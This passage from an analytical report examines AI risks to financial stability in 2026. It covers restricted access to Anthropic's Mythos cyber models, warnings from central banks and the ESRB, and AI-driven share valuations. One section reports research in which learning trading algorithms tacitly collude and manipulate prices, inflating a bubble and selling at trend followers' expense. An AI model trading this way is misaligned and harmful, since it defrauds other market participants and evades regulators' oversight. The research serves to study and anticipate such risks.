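The assumption reflected recent experience. Anthropic and OpenAI at first gave access to their cyber models mainly to American institutions and then to a few other countries, but not to the EU. CPO Magazine reported that the European Commission and finance ministers asked Anthropic for access without success, while OpenAI said it would offer GPT-5.5 to dozens of EU organisations. To partly fill the gap, the ECB encouraged American banks with access to share their findings with excluded European ones, according to FStech's *ECB summons bank leaders to urgent meeting on AI-driven cybersecurity risks*. Both developers later gave access to some EU institutions, though not from every member state.

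On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's non-citizen employees. Anthropic said it believed there had been a misunderstanding, but it disabled both models for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) called the order an escalation in America's use of export controls on AI, and advised companies to consider whether they needed to check their users' nationality.

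American customers lost access to the models too. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) described frustration across the cybersecurity and technology industries. A bank in any country that has reorganised its defences around one model can be left vulnerable if it suddenly loses access to that model.

The suspension was short. Euronews' *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 to certain US organisations* (2026) reported the first step on 27 June. Three days later, Anthropic announced that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026). MeriTalk reported that Fable 5 was due back worldwide on 1 July.

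The ESRB's General Board adopted its warning in the middle of the suspension. The ESRB published its background note a week after the controls ended, but the note still described access to Anthropic's latest models as revoked and Project Glasswing as effectively halted. That account was out of date, though the ESRB was right that a foreign government could cut off access without warning.

Anthropic still chose who could use Mythos 5 after the controls were lifted, so not every bank had it. In mid-July Harriet Rees, chief information officer of Starling Bank and a government-appointed adviser on AI in banking, said that the few institutions in Britain with access to Mythos were mostly branches of American banks. Large British banks had no clear date for getting it, according to CFi.CN's *英国银行拿不到顶级AI安全模型 政府顾问紧急敲响警钟* (2026), a Chinese report on her remarks. Anthropic said it was gradually opening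 the model to institutions outside the United States.

In September, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, gained access to Mythos 5 and began testing it, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) put this three months after Anthropic released the model to selected partners. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the talks over access had taken five months and that ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

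ENISA's access is useful, but it does not let banks run the model on their own systems. In Britain, the government's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview in April, but large banks were still waiting for it three months later.

### Is unequal access itself a danger to stability?

In November the ECB returned to the subject with *Decoding the cyber-AI nexus* (2026), a study by Wendelborn and three other ECB economists. They concluded that unequal access to advanced models is a risk even for banks with strong cybersecurity, according to EconoTimes' *ECB says AI could give cyberattackers an advantage over banks* (2026).

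Banks without access to Mythos can still benefit from other people's access. If an American technology company uses Mythos to find and fix a flaw in an operating system, every bank that uses the system can install the patch. But nobody else is likely to fix software that a bank wrote for itself, or mistakes in how it connected its systems. Patches also help attackers, who can use them to work out the original flaw and then attack anyone who has not installed the patch. The more flaws that users with access find, the more patches everyone else has to install quickly. This seems the best argument for the ESRB's claim, and it applies most to banks with a lot of old software of their own.

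The gap between countries may soon narrow. The ECB's economists found that Chinese models had matched Mythos on simpler cybersecurity tests within four months of its April release, though only the most advanced models could pass harder tests. EconoTimes reported that users can often download and modify the Chinese models. Both European banks and criminals could therefore use them without an American company's permission.

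Attackers may not need the strongest model. *A Mythos moment?*, a bulletin by BIS staff (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026), puts the computing cost of a full attack at $5,000 to $10,000 with Mythos Preview, about a fifth of that with other leading models, and as little as $50 to $100 with the cheapest. These figures cover running the models and do not show that an attack with the cheapest would succeed. But an attacker who can afford many attempts may need only one to work.

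Aldasoro and colleagues point out that a defender has to protect every system all the time, while an attacker needs only one way in. Attackers could therefore gain even if both sides adopted the models at the same pace. Frank Elderson, vice-chair of the ECB's supervisory board, told banks in May that lack of access to Mythos was no excuse for being unprepared, according to Invezz (2026). A bank can install patches faster, replace old systems and practise restoring its services without a frontier AI model.

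The ESRB offers little direct evidence that unequal access to AI models threatens financial stability. It cites no bank that was hacked because it lacked a model. Its fears about funding costs are untested, as is its claim that giving only some institutions or countries access would fragment the EU's single market in finance. The ECB's study cannot settle the matter, because its attack records cover publicly reported incidents that were political or involved critical infrastructure, and omit many ransomware attacks for profit. On this evidence, unequal access probably makes other weaknesses worse, but the case that it could destabilise the system by itself is weak.

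Developers restricted access to these models because they feared misuse, and each new user adds another place from which a model could leak. The ESRB expects malicious actors to obtain comparable models eventually, perhaps through leaks or theft. It asks for "adequate and proportionate access" for the EU and its member states while objecting to arrangements that favour certain kinds of institution. It does not say how to choose users if access must stay limited.

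The other remedy is to depend less on foreign developers. The ESRB called on the EU to build up its capacity, expertise and "strategic autonomy". A day earlier, Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026) had also urged the EU to invest in AI defences and rely less on American models, in the Carnegie Europe paper *When AI Agents Attack*. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) recommended cooperation among middle powers, arguing that earlier cyber crises showed they are stronger together. All of this will take time, and the ECB's economists found that European models were improving more slowly than American and Chinese ones. European banks will therefore probably still need foreign models during the years that worry the ESRB most.

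## Other views: that the risks are contained, and that regulation is too slow

Some economists, investors and bankers thought the danger was smaller than the two warnings implied. Others, including senior officials at the ECB and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), worried more that rules and supervisors were falling behind. Both groups attended the ECB's annual forum in Sintra from 29 June to 1 July, a week before the warnings came out. The Next Web's *AI’s hopes and fears take over the world’s big central-bank gathering* (2026) reported that the participants left uneasy and without agreeing on an answer.

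### Patient lenders and real profits

Torsten Slok, chief economist of the American investment firm Apollo Global Management, made the fullest case that the risks are contained. In *AI and Financial Stability* (2026), he told the forum to expect a "gradual and broadly positive transition, with manageable risks along the way".

According to Slok, pension funds, insurers and sovereign wealth funds are paying for much more of the AI boom than they did of the late-1990s technology boom, which relied on share sales and short-term bank credit. A pension fund that owes money over the next 20 years can wait for prices to recover, whereas a bank's depositors can withdraw their money overnight. These investors would still lose money if AI disappointed, but Slok expects the losses to come slowly and without panic selling. He cites research that found insurers steadied prices in past downturns.

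Slok also thinks the borrowers are strong, because the hyperscalers can repay their bonds with income from large and varied businesses. Many privately financed data centres come with a guarantee from one of these companies or from a chipmaker, and the lenders can claim the land and chips if the loans aren't repaid. He adds that technologies used across the economy have tended to create more demand for infrastructure than builders could supply.

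The guarantees and collateral would protect a lender well if a single project failed, but much less if demand for AI computing fell everywhere, because the guarantor would earn less just as used chips and half-empty data centres lost value. Strong demand in the long run also doesn't rule out a crash on the way. Tiff Macklem, governor of the Bank of Canada, said at Sintra that the internet "proved to be better than anybody imagined", but the dotcom bubble happened anyway. Reuters' *Analysis-AI hopes and fears dominate global central bank meet* (2026) quoted his remark alongside comparisons with the British railway mania of the 1840s.

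Slok works for Apollo, a large private lender with an interest in the matter. In his paper, he asks supervisors to examine public markets at least as closely as private ones.

Tobias Adrian, who runs the IMF's work on capital markets, has no such interest, and he offered a different reason for calm. In *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability*, Adrian (2026) told the forum that American share valuations had been around the 95th percentile of their historical range earlier in the year but had since moved closer to the 80th. He said prices had adjusted somewhat and profits had kept beating forecasts. Higher profits lower a valuation even if the share price doesn't change. A £100 share in a company that earns £4 per share trades at 25 times earnings, and if earnings rise to £5, it trades at 20 times.

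Adrian also saw investors distinguishing between companies. Some chipmakers' shares had soared, while shares in parts of the software industry had fallen sharply. He would expect prices to rise indiscriminately in a classic bubble, so he concluded that this was not one, "at least so far".

Adrian was much less relaxed about debt. The big technology companies were raising about half the money for their AI investment in credit markets, and their chips could become obsolete before the loans fell due, even if a data centre like Slok's lasted 20 years. He also doubted that AI companies could keep charging high prices while they competed with one another and with free models. "The leverage on both sides is very worrisome for financial stability," he said of AI companies and their investors, according to ChannelNews' *AI boom sparks warning from top economists as financial risks mount*. His speech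 supports the optimists on share prices up to that summer, but it supports the Bank on borrowing.

At a June webinar reported by SAFE (2026), a Frankfurt research institute, ECB economist Glenn Schepens said euro area financial institutions also appeared to have little direct exposure to private credit, though trouble could still reach them through wider markets. Slok described one way this could happen. Investors seeking higher returns have pushed down the extra interest that riskier European governments and companies pay. If enthusiasm for AI faded, that extra interest could jump, even for borrowers with little connection to AI.

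### AI as a help to defenders

The calmer view of cyber risk is that AI speeds up a familiar problem and also helps to solve it. UK Finance (2026), the trade body for British banks, made the first point in its response to the Bank's report, saying that the underlying risks were not new and that firms needed to do the basics consistently well: install patches quickly, control who can enter their systems, and practise recovering from an attack. It also pointed out that the official tests had not shown AI models could reliably break into well-defended targets.

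There is considerable evidence that AI helps defenders. UK Finance reported that Anthropic had identified 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in open-source software. The security company Palo Alto Networks listed 26 publicly recorded vulnerabilities in its May update, compared with fewer than five in a normal month.

But someone has to repair the flaws. Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 of its candidate flaws, about 7% of the total, to the people responsible for the software. Some of the rest may be false alarms, but checking them also takes work. UK Finance itself called the growing number of known vulnerabilities a systemic risk.

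The point about well-defended targets has also weakened since July. On 1 December the UK's AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its most difficult simulated company network in every completed run. The network was hardened, but it had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models some extra access.

Kristalina Georgieva, the IMF's managing director, said in Brussels in June that the new models could help organisations find and fix weaknesses faster, but could also be turned on financial infrastructure "in the wrong hands". She described market turmoil caused by changing expectations of AI as unlikely but potentially very damaging, according to Digital Watch's *IMF chief calls for stronger cooperation on AI-related cybersecurity risks*.

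### Harm from success as well as failure

Slok's best-known point at Sintra was that AI could harm financial stability whether it did better or worse than expected. If it does better, he expects machines to replace workers one industry after another, perhaps over a decade or more. Unemployment in routine jobs could then rise and strain government budgets. AI share prices could also keep climbing, making losses larger if investors later changed their minds.

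If AI does worse than expected, the damage would come sooner. Share prices would fall as investors cut their profit forecasts, and AI companies would find it harder to refinance their loans. Slok still expects this to be more orderly than earlier technology busts, because the lenders are patient.

A private credit fund that lends to both software companies and data centres could lose on both, even if AI succeeds as a technology. Private credit funds have lent heavily to software companies, and investors fear that AI will take those companies' customers. Lending to data centres as well may not offset those losses. If competition made AI very cheap, software companies could lose customers to it while data centre owners earned too little to repay their debts.

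Economists disagree about how many jobs AI puts at risk. Reuters described a fear of mass unemployment that cuts spending and causes a recession. Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's chief economist, replied that AI's ability to help with a task does not mean it will replace the person doing it. OpenAI benefits if people believe him, but the distinction is fair.

### Trading algorithms that learn to manipulate prices

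Itay Goldstein, a finance professor at the University of Pennsylvania, described a problem at Sintra that current rules may miss. He and his colleagues Winston Dou and Yan Ji built simulated markets and let learning algorithms trade in them. The algorithms could not communicate, but they learned to limit competition with one another, and more advanced ones learned to manipulate prices.

Goldstein (2026) explains in *AI Trading in Financial Markets* that the algorithms use Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error. Each algorithm keeps a table of estimated profits for every action in every situation, and updates it after each trade. Ignoring the value of later trades, if the entry for a trade is £100, the trade makes only £60, and the algorithm gives new results a weight of 10%, the entry falls to £96. The algorithm tries many actions at first, then increasingly chooses those that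 have worked best.

In the first experiment, the algorithms played speculators with private information about an asset's value. If two funds learn that a £10 share is really worth £12 and both rush to buy, the price jumps and neither makes much. If both buy slowly, the price stays low for longer and both make more, but each is tempted to get ahead of the other. Human traders would normally need an illegal agreement to hold back.

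The algorithms held back without an agreement, in two different ways. When prices contained little random noise, each algorithm learned that trading too aggressively pushed the price past a threshold and set off aggressive trading by the others, which lost it more than it had gained. When there was a lot of noise, the algorithms learned badly, permanently dropping an aggressive strategy after it lost money a few times through bad luck. Goldstein calls the second way "artificial stupidity". At medium levels of noise the algorithms did not collude. When they did collude, the market became less liquid, meaning harder to trade in without moving the price, and prices reflected less of what the speculators knew.

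In the second experiment, the algorithms had some ability to plan ahead, and the market also contained traders who follow trends. When the asset's true value rose, the algorithms bought together and drove the price up too far. They then sold together, at the trend followers' expense. In his slides for the forum, Goldstein (2026) calls the result a bubble followed by a "crash-like reversal".

Market regulators usually look for messages between traders, or for signs of intent, before they act against collusion. They would find neither here, so Goldstein thinks rules for algorithms may need to be different from rules for people.

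He also argues that his results should carry over to real markets unusually well, since an algorithm cannot distinguish a laboratory from a stock exchange. That is true, but a real market would be very different from the laboratory one. Trading firms limit their potential losses, change their software and compete with people who have other sources of information. Goldstein himself expects such people to remain in the market.

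The risk also depends on the type of AI. In May, ECB researchers reported that Q-learning algorithms coordinated closely in a simulation but were prone to extreme behaviour like a bank run. Large language models were less prone to this but behaved less predictably. Goldstein's results may therefore have little bearing on trading agents built on language models. Such agents could have a different weakness. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a survey of the research, notes that agents running the same model may share its errors.

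Nobody has shown that algorithms are manipulating real markets in this way. Researchers cannot easily check, because they have no data on which traders use which algorithms. Regulators could start by collecting this data, which would be useful whether or not Goldstein is right.

### Central bankers on the limits of regulation

In a speech in Venice on 17 June, eight days before the ESRB's General Board adopted its warning, Christine Lagarde argued that AI could cause a financial crisis. She said such crises had destroyed more jobs and savings than technology ever had. She wanted countries to govern AI together, as they had agreed during the Cold War to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, according to The Next Web's *ECB’s Lagarde says AI could trigger financial crises* (2026).

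The comparison is useful because rival powers signed those treaties, and any agreement on AI would need both the United States and China. It is less useful as a guide to enforcement, because making fuel for a bomb takes large plants that inspectors can visit, while a thief could copy an AI model without anyone noticing.

Lagarde told Europe to prepare, saying, "We cannot stop artificial intelligence, even with our sound regulations." The ECB had already tested 109 banks against a severe cyberattack, and the banks had fixed most of the weaknesses it found. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Lagarde says we are deeply vulnerable when it comes to AI* reported that she also drew attention to Europe's reliance on a few companies in one foreign country. Days earlier, American export controls had cut off access to Anthropic's newest models.

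She said that when share prices and private debt have both risen sharply in the past, a financial crisis has followed within two years about one time in seven. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Markets Lagarde's comments dampen optimism Europe also feels the impact* reported that she thought growth in private debt was still contained, so the conditions for such a crisis were not yet in place. But the trend worried her, and she said a collapse of the AI boom would reach Europe.

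As a remedy, Lagarde proposed closer integration of Europe's capital markets, which is also meant to help the EU catch up in AI. She returned to the subject in Geneva in August. Vasques and Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *Overcome market fragmentation or miss the AI train, Lagarde warns the EU* that EU lawmakers hoped for a deal by the end of the year but remained divided over central supervision of those markets. The law she thought was coming too slowly was therefore about finance in general, and AI was an additional reason to pass it quickly.

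Georgieva used stronger language, saying models like Mythos "can be used to destroy the financial system". She too asked mainly for cooperation between countries and more public spending on cybersecurity. Earlier in the year she had warned that the international monetary system was not ready for AI-driven cyber risks.

Adrian expects AI agents to make more lending decisions by themselves, and wants to know how they will behave in a downturn. An agent might lend to hundreds of restaurants because their card takings have looked healthy for five years, even though it has no data on how restaurants fare in a recession. If many banks used similar agents, they could all make the same mistake. A supervisor who asked why a bank had approved the loans might get no useful answer, because the agents are, in Adrian's words, "a little bit black box."

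He made a similar point about trading. Stock exchanges have circuit breakers, but privately traded loans and bonds often have no such safeguard, and AI could bring fast automated trading to those markets. He did not want to slow innovation. Regulators had begun to issue guidance on AI in lending, he said, but the real test would come in a downturn, after the banks had already made the loans.

### The Treasury Committee's report

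Six months before the July warnings, British MPs accused regulators of waiting too long. UK Parliament's *AI in financial services* (2025) records that the Treasury Committee opened an inquiry into AI in financial services in February 2025 and published its report on 20 January 2026. The committee said the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury were taking a "wait and see" approach.

The committee asked the Bank and the FCA to run stress tests designed for AI-driven market shocks. Jonathan Hall, an external member of the FPC, had told the MPs that such a test would be valuable. The committee also wanted the Treasury to name the main AI and cloud companies by the end of 2026 as critical third parties, which are suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system. UK authorities can oversee these suppliers directly once the Treasury has named them, but it had not named any in more than a year.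 During the inquiry, an outage at Amazon's cloud business knocked Lloyds Banking Group and other companies offline, Claims Journal (2026) reported.

The Treasury first responded by appointing two "AI Champions", Harriet Rees of Starling Bank and Rohit Dhawan of Lloyds, to help financial firms adopt AI safely. Both work for banks that any new rules would cover. In its formal reply, the Treasury agreed with the MPs that safe adoption offered large benefits, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026).

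Sarah Breeden rejected the charge on the Bank's behalf on 1 April. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026) described years of work, including guidance on how banks should manage their models, an industry forum, and a survey of AI use every two years. She wrote that the evidence suggested financial firms were not yet using advanced AI in ways that threatened the whole system, but she expected the risks to grow, "potentially rapidly".

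She gave the MPs part of what they wanted on stress tests. She said the Bank was studying a range of AI scenarios to inform its wider tests and working to add AI to its cyber exercises, but she did not promise a separate AI test. She also said the Treasury was still gathering evidence on critical third parties, and gave no date.

Her letter shows that the Bank had been paying attention, which answers the charge as the MPs worded it. It is weaker evidence that the Bank could act in time. Most of the work she listed was research, guidance and discussion, and by the end of June she had told the Sintra forum that the new models' cyber skills had surprised the Bank. A survey every two years is also slow for this technology. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, the rate she cited at Sintra, it would grow 64-fold between surveys.

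The case for holding back is respectable. A contributor to Eurofi's *Scaling AI in the EU financial sector* (2026), a collection of views from the finance industry and its regulators, argued in March that the EU should apply its existing rules properly before adding another layer for AI in finance. Rules written early can also address the wrong risk. A law drafted in 2024 on chatbots giving bad financial advice would have done little about Mythos. But these are arguments against detailed rules, and the MPs had mostly asked for tests and the use of existing powers.

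### The questions in dispute

The Bank, the ESRB, the optimists and the critics of slow regulation disagree mainly about six questions of fact, though the ESRB's warning covers only the questions about cyber risk, suppliers and supervision.

1. Will AI companies earn enough to justify their share prices? Adrian drew comfort from profits that had beaten forecasts, while the FPC worried about how much future growth investors had already paid for.
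2. How much would investors have to sell if those prices fell? Slok's pension funds could wait, but the hedge funds that concern the Bank might not be able to.
3. Will data centres earn enough to repay their debts before their chips go out of date? The answer also determines how much Slok's collateral is worth.
4. Can banks install repairs before attackers exploit the flaws? The ESRB expects attackers to have the advantage for several years, while UK Finance puts more trust in basic defences done well.
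5. How many banks would stop working if one large cloud or AI company failed, and for how long? Isabel Schnabel of the ECB's executive board warned at Sintra that an attack on a big cloud provider could hit several institutions at once.
6. Can supervisors spot a new danger and respond before it does serious damage? Breeden thought the Bank's monitoring would let it act when needed, and the Treasury Committee doubted it.

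## Are AI share prices too high, and what would a fall do?

American shares were very expensive by historical standards on several measures in the Bank's July report. The FPC said the risk of a sharp fall was high, but it did not say that shares were overpriced, because that depends on profits AI companies have yet to earn. Bank staff estimated how a sharp fall might affect Britain.

### How the Bank judges share prices

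The price-to-earnings ratio divides a company's share price by its yearly profit per share. One year's profit can mislead, because profits collapse in a recession and make even a cheap share look expensive. The cyclically adjusted price-to-earnings ratio (CAPE) divides the price by average yearly profit per share over the past ten years, adjusted for inflation. Edison Group, an investment research firm, puts the ratio's peak in the dotcom bubble at 44 in its note *AI’s bubble watch*. By October 2025 the S&P 500's CAPE was close to its dotcom peak, mainly because of AI shares, according to the Bank of England's *All chips in!* (2025), a short staff analysis.

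The July report uses the excess yield, a figure derived from the CAPE. If an index costs 40 times its average annual profits, those profits equal 2.5% of its price. If government bonds pay 2% a year after inflation, the excess yield is 0.5 percentage points. This is roughly the extra return shareholders get for taking more risk than bondholders, so a low figure means shares are expensive compared with bonds.

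By late June the S&P 500's excess yield was nearing the low levels last seen in the dotcom bubble. The Bank of England found that even without the top 30 AI-related shares it was around its lowest since 2007, which suggests that optimism about AI was not the only reason for high prices. Interest rates are part of the reason the excess yield is low compared with earlier years. For much of the period after 2008, government bonds paid little or nothing after inflation, which kept the excess yield high even when shares were not cheap.

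The CAPE makes a company with fast-growing profits look more expensive than it is. Suppose a share costs £200, and the company's profits have grown by 25% a year for a decade to reach £10 a share. Ignoring inflation, the average profit over those ten years is about £4.46 a share, so the CAPE is about 45, above the S&P 500's dotcom peak. Yet the share costs 20 times this year's profit, and 16 times next year's if the growth continues. The excess yield has the same flaw, because it uses the same ten-year average.

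The Bank therefore repeated the calculation with forecasts of profits three years ahead, and the excess yield was still unusually low. This is a better test for AI companies, but the forecasts may be wrong. In the example, another three years of 25% growth would bring profits to nearly £20 a share, so a buyer might think a share price of £200 was only about ten times future profits. If profits stopped growing now, the buyer would have paid 20 times profits.

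At Sintra, the IMF's Tobias Adrian put American valuations near the 80th percentile of their historical range, which sounds less alarming than the Bank's comparison with the dotcom bubble. The difference may arise because the excess yield, unlike an ordinary price-to-earnings ratio, accounts for bond yields.

Investors can't use any of these measures to predict when prices will fall. Alan Greenspan, then head of the US Federal Reserve, raised the possibility of "irrational exuberance" in December 1996, and the S&P 500 roughly doubled before it crashed in 2000.

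### Half of the American share market

AI companies made up about half of the S&P 500 by June 2026, so a saver with £100 in a fund that tracks the index had about £50 in them, perhaps without having chosen to invest in AI. If AI shares fell by 40% and all others held steady, the index would fall by about 20%. The same drop in AI shares would have lowered the index by about 10% in 2022, when AI companies made up about a quarter of it.

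The S&P 500 accounts for around half the value of the world's share markets, so its AI companies alone account for about a quarter. AI companies also make up a large part of some East Asian indices. A British pension fund that invests worldwide is therefore much more exposed to AI than the FTSE 100 is.

The figure of one half overstates how much of the index depends on AI. The Bank counted companies held by AI-focused investment funds, and some of those companies have large businesses outside AI. Alphabet, for example, still earns most of its money from advertising, so it would probably lose less from an AI disappointment than a company that sells only AI chips.

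New listings could make the market still more concentrated. In 2026 SpaceX, which is partly an AI company, held the largest stock market listing in history, and the Bank expected OpenAI and Anthropic to list too. Anthropic listed on 19 November. Troise and Veiga (2026) reported in *Bruising sell-off in artificial intelligence stocks continued* that its shares fell 9.1% the next day.

### The case that profits will catch up

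In October 2025 the typical AI share cost 31 times the profits that analysts expected over the next 12 months, compared with 19 times for the S&P 500. If both prices rose at the same rate, the AI company's profits would have to grow about 10% a year faster than the index's for five years to make the two ratios equal. That is a large gap, but successful technology companies have achieved it.

According to the Bank of England, staff at the Bank of Italy found that AI share prices were justifiable if the forecast growth happened. Profits have also been better than expected since then. In July the Bank of England attributed part of the rise in share prices to good profit reports for the first quarter of 2026, whereas many dotcom companies had no profits.

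It is harder to know whether so many companies can all meet their forecasts at once. Chipmakers sell to data centre owners, who can keep buying only if their own customers pay enough for AI. Some technology companies also invest in AI companies that then buy their products, which makes it harder to tell how much demand comes from outside the industry. The ECB said in its November *Financial Stability Review* (2026) that valuations depended on "very ambitious earnings expectations".

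The Bank of England lists three assumptions behind those expectations. One is that there will be enough capacity. AI companies need processors, memory chips, cooling equipment and the machines that print circuits onto silicon. A few specialised companies make many of these, and much of chip production is in East Asia. An earthquake or blockade there could delay data centres around the world and reduce the profits of otherwise healthy companies.

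Profit forecasts also assume that AI will become capable and cheap enough for businesses to use it widely. AI companies often charge by the token, a small chunk of text that a model reads or writes. An AI agent working through a long task may use far more tokens than a chatbot answering one question, so a business might find that the agent works well but costs too much. AI companies could cut prices to attract such customers, but they would then earn less from each task.

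The last assumption is that investors will keep providing money. Chipmakers, builders and electricity suppliers all depend on spending by the five hyperscalers. If lenders became more cautious and the hyperscalers cut their plans by a third, all these suppliers could miss their profit forecasts in the same year, so owning shares in 20 of them would not protect an investor much.

Progress in AI can also bring AI shares down. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced a reasoning model that led investors to question how much computing power AI would need. Shares in many of the companies that supply AI developers fell, even though cheaper AI is good for the businesses that use it and might eventually increase demand for chips. Bank staff also acknowledged that AI could transform the economy so much that existing share prices would prove too low.

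### The Bank's crash scenario

Bank staff modelled a crash that begins in the United States when investors lose faith in AI's productivity and profits. American shares fall by 45% over six quarters, nearly as much as the S&P 500 lost in the dotcom crash. Credit spreads, the extra interest companies pay compared with governments, rise by 3.5 percentage points. The dollar also weakens and stays weak.

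UK GDP falls by 2.2 percentage points as a result. For an economy that produces about £3 trillion a year, this would mean losing roughly £66 billion of output. The scenario attributes the damage to these channels:

| Channel | Share of the effect | Approximate fall in UK GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Higher credit spreads | About 50% | 1.1 percentage points |
| Lower share prices | About 36% | 0.8 percentage points |
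| Everything else | About 14% | 0.3 percentage points |

Higher borrowing costs therefore do more harm to Britain than the fall in share prices. If a British company's credit spread rose by the full 3.5 percentage points when it refinanced a £100 million loan, it would pay £3.5 million more in interest each year, even if it had never used AI. It might then cancel a new factory or cut jobs. Lower share prices make it harder for companies to raise money by selling new shares. They also make people with pensions and investments feel poorer, so those people may spend less.

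The Bank concluded that British banks would cope with the AI scenario because they had already passed stress tests of worse recessions. In a stress test, the Bank works out how many loans would go bad in an imaginary downturn and whether each bank's capital could absorb the losses. The economic damage in the AI scenario fell within the range covered by the 2024 and 2025 tests.

But an AI crash might also strain banks in ways an ordinary recession would not. The Bank compared the AI scenario's effects on the economy with those in the earlier tests, but reported no separate estimate of what banks might lose on loans to AI companies or to funds that had invested in them. A bank with many such loans could lose more than the fall in GDP would suggest. The earlier tests are good evidence that banks could survive the recession, but weaker evidence about these loans.

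The speed of a fall matters too. A steady fall of 45% over six quarters is about 9.5% a quarter, which gives investors time to adjust. If most of the fall came in a few days, investors who have borrowed to buy shares could run into trouble much sooner. The July report warns that hedge funds and exchange-traded funds that use borrowing could make a fall worse.

The scenario also leaves out a breakdown in government bond markets. American and British government debt rises relative to GDP, but investors keep trading the bonds normally. The Bank said the consequences for financial stability could have been more significant if those markets had come under pressure. The scenario therefore supports the conclusion that British banks could survive an AI crash alone, but it provides little evidence about the case that worried the FPC most, in which several markets fail together.

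In October 2025, Bank staff described another way an AI downturn could threaten financial stability. A one-gigawatt data centre needs an estimated 20,000 to 40,000 tonnes of copper. If companies cancelled many such sites, copper prices could fall sharply and traders who had bet on a rise might be unable to pay their losses. The staff pointed to the nickel market in 2022, when the threat of large defaults forced the London Metal Exchange to suspend trading. They did not estimate how likely a similar crisis in copper was.

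In autumn 2025 they also thought that a crash would not necessarily cause severe financial instability, because investors had mostly bought into the AI boom through shares. Shareholders lose money when prices fall, but a lower share price does not itself make a company default. By July 2026 AI companies had borrowed much more, and so had some of the investors who bought their shares. This made the earlier argument less convincing, even though Britain's banks were still strong.

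### Why governments have a stake in AI growth

Investors usually judge a government's debt by its ratio to GDP. Changes in that ratio depend largely on the gap between the interest rate on the debt and the growth rate of the economy, neither adjusted for inflation. If the government does no new borrowing for public spending, next year's ratio equals this year's multiplied by one plus the interest rate and divided by one plus the growth rate.

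If a country has debt equal to 100% of GDP, pays 4% interest and grows by 4% a year, its debt stays at 100% of GDP. If growth slows to 3%, debt reaches about 110% of GDP after ten years. If nervous investors also demand 5% interest, it reaches about 121%. The government would then have to raise taxes, cut spending or borrow more.

If AI disappointed, investors would have to lower their forecasts for countries' growth as well as companies' profits. The United States would be especially exposed because AI investment supports its growth and, according to the Bank of England, it and China are driving the increase in the global debt ratio.

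A government pays higher interest only as it issues new bonds, so the damage in the example would build up gradually. But governments have been borrowing for shorter periods, so they must replace their debt sooner. Britain has some protection because the average remaining life of its debt is among the longest in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, though it too has been issuing shorter-term bonds.

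Investors often respond to a share crash by buying government bonds, which lowers governments' borrowing costs. Central banks may also cut interest rates. For the FPC's fear to come true, worries about government debt would have to outweigh both effects. This is more likely when, as in 2026, government debt is high and inflation makes central banks reluctant to cut rates. The Bank did not estimate how likely it was.

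Borrowing costs did rise in the second half of the year. The Bank of England reported in November that government bond yields were near two-decade highs in several advanced economies. On 2 December the yield on ten-year American government bonds reached 5.08%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026).

In Britain, yields rose mostly because investors expected the Bank to set higher interest rates, given expensive energy and resilient growth. In France, political and budget worries played a larger part. Disappointment with AI does not seem to have been the main cause. But the Bank thought heavy AI investment might be raising interest rates around the world by increasing demand for capital. Governments may therefore already be paying more to borrow because of the AI boom, before they know how much extra growth it will bring them.

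### What happened to share prices after July

On 1 October, *'Not everybody always wins'* (Dina, 2026) reported Bailey's warning that the AI boom could bring market shocks. The S&P 500 rose to a record on 6 October.

The S&P 500 fell by 4.4% on 5 November 2026, its worst day since April 2025, and the Nasdaq, an index with more technology companies, fell by 5.5%. Associated Press' *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026) attributed the fall to worries that expensive borrowing might slow the construction of data centres, and that governments might force a pause in it after Democratic victories in the US midterm elections. Investors doubted whether AI companies would get the finance and data centre capacity their profit forecasts depend on, even though AI models kept improving.

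On 9 November Bailey said in Zurich that investors might be paying for gains that would arrive late or never, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Governor Andrew Bailey Sees AI Aiding UK Activity* (2026). The next day Sarah Breeden said the fall in AI shares looked orderly and was not a pressing problem, according to Sina's *英国央行副行长：近期AI股抛售有序 暂不构成紧迫风险* (2026). She did not necessarily see lower prices for AI companies' shares and debt as a worry. The Bank's job is to keep the financial system working, which it can do even when investors lose a lot of money.

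Prices then fell further. On 20 November the S&P 500 lost 3.7% and ended its worst week in more than 18 months, more than 10% below its October record. The Nasdaq was lower than at the start of the year. The main share indices in Japan and South Korea each fell more than 5%. Companies in the Nasdaq lost over $4 trillion of market value that week, though prices had partly recovered by 26 November, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

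The Bank's next Financial Stability Report, published that day, described repeated swings in what investors expected AI companies to earn. It attributed some of the volatility to uncertainty about how quickly companies could build data centres. Selling by some hedge funds had made the falls in share prices worse, but the effects on other markets were limited. This supports the Bank's earlier view that a fall in shares alone need not threaten the financial system, though the fall was small. American shares had dropped by a little over 10%, less than a quarter of the fall in the Bank's scenario.

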